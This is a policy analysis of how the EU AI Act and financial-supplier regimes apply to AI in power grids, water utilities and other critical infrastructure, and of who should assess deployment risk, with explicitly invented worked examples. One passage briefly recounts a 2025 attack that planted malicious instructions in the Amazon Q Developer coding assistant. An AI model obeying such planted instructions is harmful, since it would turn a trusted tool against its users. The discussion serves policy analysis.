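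The AI Act Service Desk also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that infrastructure can operate without an AI system. It counts a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges as a safety component, noting that the system is an extra protection the bridge doesn't need to operate, but it excludes a system that predicts road maintenance needs partly because the road can operate without it. In another example, the Service Desk says a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but it doesn't classify the forecasting system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

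The control-room assistant from earlier sections, which drafts switching instructions for engineers to approve, might or might not count as high-risk. Like the outage warnings, it only gives advice, which is an argument against including it. But the Commission counts the translation tool as high-risk, even though it only passes words between people, because those words help to keep transport safe. A wrong switching instruction could electrocute a repair crew, which is a strong argument for counting the assistant as high-risk too.

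The July amendments strengthen that argument. The new rule on dangerous failures applies to the whole Act, and the Commission drafted its examples before the EU adopted the rule. A company could reply that Annex III still covers only systems "intended" as safety components, so an unintended danger does not bring a system within its scope. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively, because the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

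The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026. It extended its consultation by a month, to July 23, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Service Desk still called the guidelines a draft in late October.

### Which operators and sectors the entry covers

A system can perform a safety function and still fall outside the infrastructure entry because of who operates it. McCann FitzGerald report that, under the draft, the entry covers a system only if its operator is a "critical entity", meaning one its government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

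The size of an operator's possible harm enters the test at designation, when governments choose which entities are critical. In separate guidelines, the European Commission (2025) encouraged governments to base that choice on how large and how likely a disruption of each entity's service would be. This is sensible for operators considered one at a time, but it works less well for fifty small utilities that share one assistant, since each might be too small to designate even if a joint failure would be serious. In September 2025, Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported that most governments had yet to implement the directive.

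Operators don't have to tell a supplier whether they are critical entities. They can instead ask in their purchasing documents for a product that meets the high-risk rules. An integrator that receives no such request may not know that its product is high-risk at one customer's site.

Banks and hospitals come under other parts of the Act:

- In finance, Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. It excludes fraud detection, so the fraud assistant in the previous section would not be high-risk. The entry protects people who apply for loans or insurance, not the stability of banks.
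- In health care, most high-risk systems are medical devices or parts of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A tool that drafts discharge summaries would probably escape if its maker sells it for paperwork and not for diagnosis or treatment.
- Chemical plants are not in the infrastructure entry. AI in a plant may still be a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel or a machine.

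### One grid assistant and three companies

Suppose a developer sells cloud access to its model. An integrator uses the model to build a product that checks whether a power line is dead before a repair crew touches it. A utility that is a critical entity buys the product. The purpose of the check is to protect the crew, so the product should count as a safety component.

| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties |
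|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | Document the model; explain its abilities and limits to integrators (Article 53). Agree in writing what help the integrator will get (Article 25). |
| Integrator | Provider of the high-risk system | Estimate and reduce the risks; test the system; state its accuracy; build in logging and human oversight (Articles 9 to 15). Monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. |
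| Utility | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign trained people with authority to intervene; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; suspend use and report if it becomes dangerous (Article 26). |

The integrator has by far the most work. It must estimate the product's risks in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, then reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike a capability threshold, this assessment depends on how the product is used. The integrator must also state the product's accuracy in the instructions, which would give the utility a figure that is not on CISA's list of what operators should demand. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum, so a product that wrongly reports one live line in 1,000 as dead would not automatically fail.

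Article 14 addresses automation bias by name and requires the integrator to design the product so that the people supervising it can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Here too, the Act sets no limit on the share of errors they may miss. No outside body has to check any of this before sale, because Article 43 lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance.

The developer's duties are lighter. It must tell integrators about matters such as the model's intended tasks, inputs and outputs, and training data, but it doesn't have to report the model's error rate on a particular job. Developers of open-weight models don't have to provide even this information if they release the model under a free licence and it isn't a systemic-risk model.

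The Omnibus strengthened Article 25, which now explicitly lists AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide turnover. The exemption for free and open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require an integrator that downloads a free model such as DeepSeek's R1 to have a written agreement with the model's developer, which few integrators could obtain.

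National authorities supervise AI systems used in infrastructure, even when one company makes both the model and the product, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. If a product starts reporting live power lines as dead after a model update, each regulator may have only part of the evidence.

### When the utility becomes the provider

Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The integrator is therefore the provider from the start. Article 25 moves its duties to another company that does one of three things:

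1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system already in use or on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest for a utility to do by accident. Suppose it buys an assistant that searches manuals. This resembles the Commission's maintenance-guide example, so it is not high-risk. Later, the utility gives the assistant live grid data and tells crews to use the assistant to confirm that a line is dead. The utility has now changed the assistant's purpose, so it must meet all the integrator's duties in the table.

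The assistant's original provider must then help by supplying what the Omnibus lists, including technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider had clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

It is less clear what happens if one engineer starts using the manual assistant this way without telling anyone. That looks more like misuse than a decision by the utility to change the assistant's purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the distinction.

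An integrator can't avoid the rules by selling the line check as several small tools. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft requires companies to assess a system of several agents as a whole.

### General-purpose systems that don't exclude dangerous uses

Besides models, some developers sell finished general-purpose systems, such as chatbots. The European Commission proposes to judge a general-purpose system by everything its provider publishes about it, including contracts, advertisements and usage policies. If these present the system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and don't consistently exclude high-risk ones, its intended purpose would include the high-risk tasks. The whole system would then count as high-risk, particularly if those tasks are feasible and foreseeable.

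A developer cannot rely on a ban in its terms of service if its other material contradicts the ban, for example if its website shows an engineer using the chatbot to isolate a power line.

This closes a loophole, since a provider could otherwise sell to power companies and say nothing about safety. But it fits poorly with the idea that risk depends on use. A chatbot whose terms permit safety work on the grid could become high-risk for every customer, including a retailer that uses it only to write advertisements. Anthropic's usage policy allows its models to control dangerous equipment under certain conditions, while Meta's Llama policy bans operating critical infrastructure, so Anthropic might have more difficulty here than Meta.

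A developer can avoid the problem by consistently excluding high-risk uses. That exclusion also releases it from having to help a customer who later changes the system's purpose, so customers who ignore the exclusion would get the least information about how the system fails. The rule on written agreements may still help an integrator that builds a new product on the developer's model, but only if the developer agrees to sign.

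### The impact assessment that infrastructure operators can skip

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to assess their own deployments. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong.

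The article expressly exempts systems in the infrastructure entry. The Omnibus kept that exemption and changed only the article's paperwork, by allowing cross-references to data protection assessments and requiring a template that can include them.

Article 27 gives no reason for the exemption. The most likely reason is that the assessment concerns rights such as privacy and equal treatment, whereas the infrastructure entry is mainly about physical safety. The resilience directive also requires critical entities to assess the risks to their services at least every four years. Those assessments are a poor substitute when a cloud model changes every few months, and the directive doesn't specifically require entities to examine AI. So a bank must assess a credit-scoring model before using it, but a utility can install the line check without a comparable assessment under the AI Act.

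### The new deadlines

The EU signed the Omnibus on July 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 27. The adopted text confirms the later dates for the high-risk rules:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The developer's duties under Article 53 have applied since August 2025 and were not part of the delay. AI in machinery will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of most of the AI Act, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by August 2, 2028.

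The high-risk rules don't apply to systems placed on the market before December 2, 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells one unit of a grid assistant before that date can therefore keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus does not say whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change in design. If it is, a product built on a cloud model could lose its exemption at the first major update. Otherwise, the product could stay exempt for years while its behaviour changed completely.

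### Was the delay justified?

The case for waiting is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many governments were also late to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

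Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the rules would have reduced risk. The control room in the earlier example had an expected loss of $400,000 a year, or about $530,000 over the 16-month delay. If compliance would have halved that, the delay costs about $270,000 for each such utility. Complying without standards and then redoing some of the work once they appear could cost more. The permanent exemption for older designs is harder to defend, because missing standards justify giving companies more time but don't justify exempting a product after the standards arrive.

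### Is the test too narrow?

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the draft guidelines define the high-risk category. SRD Rechtsanwälte conclude that the guidelines significantly broaden it, because they cover loosely described general-purpose systems and components that are dangerous only when they fail. William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describes the Commission as having resisted pressure to read the category expansively. The draft supports both readings because it is broad on general-purpose systems but narrow on infrastructure.

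The narrow test is practical because utilities use a lot of forecasting and maintenance software, and fully documenting every program would be expensive and prevent few accidents. Article 6(3) may also exempt some systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes it as an exception for Annex III uses that pose no significant risk of harm. McCann FitzGerald expect it to be of little use in infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor supporting task.

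The justification is weaker for language models that advise staff. SRD Rechtsanwälte note that, under the draft, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Yet the Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because it leaves the decision to the control room. In the experiments on doctors, reviewers often accepted a model's wrong answer, so the presence of a person is a poor guide to whether an error will cause harm.

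The Commission could resolve much of this in the final guidelines by asking, for each electricity example, what would happen if staff relied on the system when it was wrong or gave no warning. Demand forecasting with a wide safety margin would probably stay outside the high-risk category. An assistant that tells a crew which breakers to open would be high-risk, even if its maker describes it differently.

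## Should a model face extra duties because many businesses depend on it?

Dependence is a good reason for extra duties, but the number of users is a poor measure of it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission put extra duties on a general-purpose model partly because of how many businesses use it. Financial regulators have a better test, in which they also consider how important a supplier's service is and how hard it would be to replace. They haven't yet applied it to a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

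### How the EU designates systemic-risk models

A model can become a systemic-risk model under the Act in two ways:

- It has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- The Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

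For the second route, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. Most cover features of the model, such as its training data, autonomy and the tools it can use, but two cover its users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

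A model that reaches 10,000 business users meets one criterion for systemic risk, but the Commission still has to decide whether to classify it as a systemic-risk model. A developer could challenge that decision because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and the number of users is not a capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, concluded that using reach is legally feasible, citing the Act's preamble, which says that systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach.

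The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach by early December 2026. The criterion also seems unchanged, since the copy of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the 10,000 figure and there is no sign that the July amendments altered it. The most advanced models almost certainly pass the computing threshold anyway, so reach matters mainly for smaller models, including some that a utility could run on its own computers.

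Designation would only partly help infrastructure operators. PPC Land (2025) reproduces a Commission text that lists model evaluations, incident reports and protective measures among the extra duties. A grid company would benefit if the developer had to report serious incidents and secure the model against tampering, but it would gain much less from an evaluation of whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

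### Ten thousand shops and five grid operators

Suppose 10,000 small shops use one model to write advertisements, and five grid operators use another to draft switching instructions. Each shop produces 200 advertisements a year. With the error rate and costs from the earlier examples, the comparison is:

| | 10,000 shops | Five grid operators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per customer each year | $40 | $400,000 |
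| Expected loss for all customers each year | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of one very bad day | $2 million | $920 million |

If something goes wrong, a defective update to the shops' model spoils one advertisement in every shop, while an uncaught error from the grid operators' model causes the regional blackout described earlier. The shops' model meets the EU's presumption of high impact, but the grid operators' model has only 0.05% of the users it would need to qualify.

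The count has some use. If each shop wrote 1,000 advertisements a year, the two groups would have the same expected loss. But the shops' losses would still be small and spread out, and no shop would go bankrupt over a $200 advertisement.

A regulator could also defend the number of business users as an easily measured proxy for use in critical infrastructure. If one business customer in 1,000 runs a hospital, a water system or part of a grid, a model with 10,000 business users probably has about ten such customers. The proxy works for a popular chatbot but not for a specialised product. A model sold only to grid operators, for example, could never meet the presumption, because the EU doesn't have 10,000 grid operators.

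Counting people instead of businesses would make the problem worse. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose that larger developers report monthly user numbers. By that definition, the outage agents at California's grid operator might reach only about five analysts, although 32 million consumers depend on the grid.

The definition suits the study by Röttger and colleagues, which was mainly about bias. A chatbot that slants its answers slightly might do little harm to one user but shift public opinion if millions use it. They argue that such harm is almost certainly happening already, and that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They explicitly exclude models used in infrastructure, health care and finance, so their study doesn't support using the same count there.

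### Customers the developer never sees

Even an accurate count of registered users would miss many of the businesses that depend on a model. A utility may get the model in several ways that leave no trace in the developer's customer list:

- It buys access through a cloud platform, which holds the account.
- It buys a switching assistant from an integrator. If 40 utilities buy the same assistant, the developer may see one business customer.
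- It buys equipment with a model already built in, perhaps without knowing.
- It downloads an open-weight model. Nobody has to register, and downloads are a bad substitute for users, since one copy can serve a whole company and automated software may download the same file repeatedly.

The count can also be too high, because Annex XIII includes businesses to which a model "has been made available", whether or not they use it. If a cloud platform with 10,000 business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue, the model may already meet the presumption under a literal reading, even if only 12 customers try it.

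### How financial regulators choose critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial regulators designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that the regulators apply four criteria. In outline, they are:

1. how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
2. how important the supplier's financial customers are
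3. how far those customers' critical functions depend on the supplier, whether directly or through subcontractors
4. how difficult the supplier would be to replace

The number of customers counts towards the first criterion but doesn't decide the result.

The regulators also collect their evidence from customers, beginning with the technology contracts that firms must register under DORA, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These contracts are a much better starting point than a developer's list of registered users, because a bank can record a model that it uses through another company's product. However, the bank has to know which model the product contains.

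In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Google also develops leading AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on December 2 expected such developers to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

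The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It named the first four in July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 supplies payment technology to banks. The UK has only a few hundred banks, so Form3 could be critical to finance without having 10,000 banks as customers.

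None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have already shown that weighting AI by importance gives a different picture from a simple count. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the results of their latest survey:

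| Share of AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 33% | 39% |
| Systems that firms rate as highly material | 35% | 53% |

Dependence on outside suppliers grew by 6 percentage points across all AI systems but by 18 points among the most important systems. In total, 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI they had bought, compared with 77% for AI they had built. The figures cover narrow models as well as general-purpose ones, and firms rate their own systems, so the trend is more useful than the exact numbers.

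Designation under either regime is mainly meant to keep services running. Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. UK regulators can also make rules for designated suppliers. These powers would suit an outage or a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5, but would do less about wrong answers. Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

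The process can also be slow. In 2021, a Bank of England committee warned that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). The first designations took effect five years later. If designating AI developers took as long, a bank could replace its models many times before the developer of the first one came under direct oversight.

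### The proposal to designate the AI sector

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the President designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 existing US sectors. The group's paper *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector broadly to include companies that develop models, data centres, makers of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

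The proposal relies on four criteria that CISA developed for new sectors: the sector performs a common function, disrupting it would be debilitating, existing rules are inadequate, and it would benefit from coordination. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets these criteria, largely because many other sectors depend on a few models. Its best example is a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attacker got malicious instructions into the official product, which failed to run only because of a syntax error in the instructions.

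Designation would give the sector a lead agency, a way to share information about threats, and national security standards specific to AI. The group also wants Congress to let the government set minimum security requirements. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official whom Johnson interviewed, said that designated industries can get cybersecurity software, threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free.

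Hayden expects the government to eventually treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, but raised several difficulties. The existing information technology and telecommunications sectors might already cover them. Space and cloud computing companies have also argued for sectors of their own. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which one should lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have a large role in AI policy.

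The space industry's experience makes the overlap a serious objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledge that a 2023 campaign to designate space systems failed and that federal rules already covered parts of the industry. A narrower proposal might avoid some of the overlap. In *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), American Security Project focuses on data centres and complains that no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack.

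Either proposal could make an attack or a long outage less likely, which would benefit grid companies that depend on a model. But protecting a developer's servers doesn't make its model's advice more accurate or show which operators depend on it.

### What a better measure would need

A better measure would record three things about each important use of a model: the sector and task, the authority the operator gives the model, and the time needed to replace it. Here is how a shop and a grid operator might compare, with invented times:

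| | Small shop | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advertisements | Switching instructions |
| Authority | Drafts for approval | Drafts for approval |
| Can manage without the model for | Months | 14 days |
| Time to test and install a replacement | 1 day | 60 days |
| Time without adequate cover | None | 46 days |

Both models have the same authority, so comparing authority alone would not show the difference between them. Authority matters more when comparing models within a sector, for instance one that switches lines itself and one that only drafts instructions.

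Annex XIII comes close to measuring a model's authority, meaning what a customer allows it to do, because it considers the model's autonomy and use of tools. The AI Act Service Desk says that either can be decisive in a designation. But both describe what the model can do, and a utility can give a highly autonomous model read-only access or connect a very simple one to a breaker.

Replacement time is the easiest of the three to test, because an operator can rehearse the change. The grid operator in the table could have covered only the first two weeks of the 19-day withdrawal in June. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A firm that did this would have most of the information a regulator needs.

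Regulators could require utilities and hospitals to submit the kind of register that banks submit under DORA. They could then see whether several important operators rely on one model and would struggle to replace it at the same time. However, operators might describe a model as advisory even if staff approve everything it writes. A list of the models used in a country's power grid would also be very useful to an attacker, so regulators would have to protect it well.

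Duties based on dependence should match the harm that dependence causes. A developer whose model supports several critical operators could be required to give notice before withdrawing it, keep old versions available while customers test new ones, and warn operators directly about dangerous errors. These duties would need exceptions for legal orders and urgent security fixes. They would cost developers far less than a full set of systemic-risk evaluations and would be more useful to control-room staff.

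A developer could respond to extra duties by banning infrastructure customers, as Meta's Llama policy already does for dangerous uses. Some utilities would then buy from a developer that accepted the duties. Others might download an open-weight model. No developer can withdraw such a model from their computers, but there may also be nobody to warn them about its errors.

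## Who should assess the risk of a particular deployment?

The most promising approach is to divide the assessment among several organisations, because none can do it well alone. The developer usually knows most about how likely an error is, while the operator knows most about its consequences. The developer and the integrator would state what they tested and under what conditions, the operator would show that those conditions hold on site, and a public body would look for problems that span many sites.

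*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers and deployers often build task-specific systems together, so both can foresee the likely harms. But the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a plant depends on it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that suppliers may not disclose known faults for commercial reasons, or may not know that they have created any. Some faults appear only when components from several companies work together.

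### A small water utility

Suppose a water utility with three treatment operators supplies a town of 8,000 people. It buys an AI assistant from an integrator that has 200 similar customers and uses a leading developer's cloud model. The assistant reads the plant's sensors and recommends a chlorine dose, which a staff member checks and enters by hand. Too little chlorine could let bacteria reach people's taps.

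The assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a year. The developer's tests suggest that one in 1,000 is wrong, staff miss one error in ten, and an uncaught error costs $100,000 on average. (All the figures are invented.) The expected loss is:

2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × $100,000 = $20,000 a year

But one old sensor at this plant reports in unusual units, which the model sometimes misreads. The true error rate here is one in 100, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The developer doesn't know about the sensor, and the utility doesn't know that the model misreads it.

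| | Knows | Can afford | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates in its own tests; when a new version is due | Millions of test questions, though not expert marking of them all | The model, for every customer |
| Integrator | Which model the product uses; what customers ask it | Thousands of marked answers, with the cost spread over 200 customers | Dose limits, unit checks and the documents the model reads |
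| Utility | Its sensors, its staff and the town | A few days of testing | How staff use and check the assistant, and whether to use it at all |
| State water regulator | Problems that utilities across the state report | A few inspections per utility | The conditions for using such a product |

### Calabresi's test

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to pay for prevention, and nobody wastes money on more expensive precautions. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) is about finding the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them. This is very close to finding who should assess a risk.

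The answer can depend on facts that neither the utility nor the integrator has. Suppose a new sensor costs a utility $5,000, while adding a unit check to the integrator's software costs $20,000 and protects every customer. If only this utility has the old sensor, it should buy a new one. If five utilities have it, replacing all five would cost $25,000, so the integrator should add the check. The utility can't see how many other customers have the old sensor, and the integrator may never have asked them.

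In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) model two parties who could each prevent an accident but don't know each other's costs. Neither can predict who will have to pay for the accident. Care by one also protects the other from liability, so both spend too little on prevention. In the model, regulation avoids this problem because a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule whether or not an accident follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they assumed an ideal regulator, one that companies can't capture.

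Their model covers accidents that either party could prevent alone, such as a collision between two barges. Assessing a deployment, by contrast, requires both an error rate and an estimate of harm, because neither is of much use without the other. Calabresi's test is therefore more helpful for deciding who should do each task than for choosing one company to do the whole assessment.

### The case for the operator

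The operator controls the setting, answers to the public for safety, and can refuse to use the product. An operator that could blame its supplier would also have less reason to check for risks. CISA and its partners give operators most of the job of assessing risk. Reed and colleagues also want the regulated company to be primarily responsible, but they want regulators to hold developers and integrators accountable for the risks they create and could prevent. Microsoft, which sells AI services to regulated companies, funded their research.

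The water utility could probably find this fault with a small test. The assistant's true error rate on questions from the utility's own plant is one in 100, so asking it 300 of them would give the utility about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Marking the answers would take 25 hours. The developer could ask a million general questions without finding the fault.

To confirm an error rate below one in 1,000, the utility would have to check 3,000 answers. This would take one of its three operators more than six weeks, and the developer might update the model before the operator finished. If the utility did the whole assessment, nobody would assess rare errors or the next version of the model, or check whether other customers had the same fault.

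Making users responsible for risks they can't control can also give suppliers an excuse to neglect those risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which makes it less effective when those users lack practical control.

### The case for the developer

A developer can test a model once for thousands of customers and fix a fault for all of them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that found developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as the gap between what developers and operators know widens. The paper concludes that developers should bear more of the liability, but it is about catastrophes. Its argument is weaker for an assistant when a person checks every recommendation.

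Central testing would still save a lot of work. If all 200 utilities marked 3,000 answers each, it would take them 50,000 hours in total, while the developer or the integrator could do the same test once in 250 hours. But a developer working alone would miss the old sensor and couldn't tell whether the night shift really checks each dose.

### The case for dividing the work

Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the most detailed version of this position in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guide written mainly for developers. Under their main principle, a company should take on an assessment task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain. They divide the tasks like this:

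- Developers test what requires direct access to the model or its training data, identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and pass on what they know about its limits and past incidents.
- Integrators and deployers establish the context of their own use, assess the risks there, ask for any information they lack, and report serious faults back to the developer.

Barrett and colleagues also tell developers to consider whether a model's errors could affect several high-stakes fields at once. This goes further than the capability thresholds, which do not cover ordinary errors.

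In a one-page statement, the integrator might tell the water utility that it tested a named version of the model on 3,000 questions and found no errors. It would also explain that all the readings in the test were in milligrams per litre and less than ten minutes old, and that it assumed a trained person would check every dose against a hand-measured sample. The utility could compare these conditions with its plant in an afternoon. It would discover that the old sensor uses different units, and would replace the sensor or stop the assistant from reading it.

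If each utility also marked 300 answers of its own, the integrator would spend 250 hours and its customers a combined 5,000, which together is about a tenth of the time 200 full assessments would take.

This works only if the integrator thinks to state the assumption about units. Otherwise, the local test is the only protection. The Berkeley principle also lets each company judge whether it is well placed to do a task, so a developer and an integrator could each leave it to the other. A contract or regulator would have to assign the tasks. The EU's code of practice requires named responsibilities for risk, but only within the developer, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

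### The case for a public body

A regulator has no product to sell, can compel companies to answer, and can observe many sites. *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), recommended a national observatory to study the strengths and weaknesses of infrastructure. Carpenter (2026) argued in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government should have the most severe AI risks priced, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. A price would be most useful where companies have no record of losses to learn from.

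Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand information from developers and fine them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cites Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly received questions about their compliance. Those questions concern the models and the companies' safety practices, so the answers would be of little help in assessing the risk of using a model at a particular water plant.

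A state water regulator could learn much more about the assistant than a single utility could. At the developer's claimed error rate, one utility would have an uncaught error about once every five years, which is too rarely to learn from. The integrator's 200 customers would together have about 40 a year. If they had to report every error they later discovered, the regulator could spot a common fault within months.

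But the regulator couldn't inspect every plant after every update. If it took six months to approve a version and the developer released a new one every three, utilities would always be using an outdated model or an unapproved one. The regulator would also have trouble judging how carefully the night shift checks doses, since staff would probably be more careful during an inspection. The operator is therefore better placed to assess the risk, though the regulator can usefully check that it has done so.

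### How other industries divide the work

| | Supplier | Buyer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Tests a part against stated assumptions about the car | Shows that the assumptions hold in its own model of car | Authorities approve new types of car in the EU; US carmakers certify their own |
| Aircraft | Shows that a part meets a minimum standard | Shows that the part is safe in a particular aircraft | Aviation authority approves the part and, separately, its installation |
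| Medical devices | Tests the device for a stated use and investigates problems | Uses the device as intended, trains staff and reports serious harm | A regulator or accredited body reviews most higher-risk devices |
| Cloud computing | Secures its data centres and services | Secures its own accounts, data and settings | Mostly private audits |

The car industry's method is the closest match to the integrator's one-page statement. A supplier develops a part, called a "safety element out of context", based on assumptions about the car it will go into. For instance, a supplier of brake sensors might assume that the car will notice a lost signal within 50 milliseconds and switch to a backup. If a carmaker's design takes 200 milliseconds, the assumption fails, and one of the two companies has to change its design or justify the difference. The method suits a sensor because its job is narrow and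 it stays the same after sale, neither of which is usually true of a cloud language model.

Aviation has the clearest rule. In the United States, a supplier's authorisation to make a part to the required standard does not give an airline permission to install it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a model's test results would never count as approval to connect it to a plant. Someone would have to assess each installation, even if thousands of other customers already used the model.

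Medical regulators approve a device for a stated use, and the manufacturer of a heart monitor can test it for that use. The developer of a general-purpose model has no stated use to test for, but an integrator that uses the model in an assistant sold for choosing chlorine doses has a specific use to test.

The AI industry's present arrangement most resembles cloud computing, where a contract divides security work between provider and customer, and customers can easily get their part wrong. In 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One and took data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank's storage on Amazon Web Services. The OCC, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. A small water utility has far fewer security staff than Capital One had, so it may be more likely to make such a mistake.

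### Evidence from the place of use

A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows how good this evidence can be for a narrow system. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists using AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

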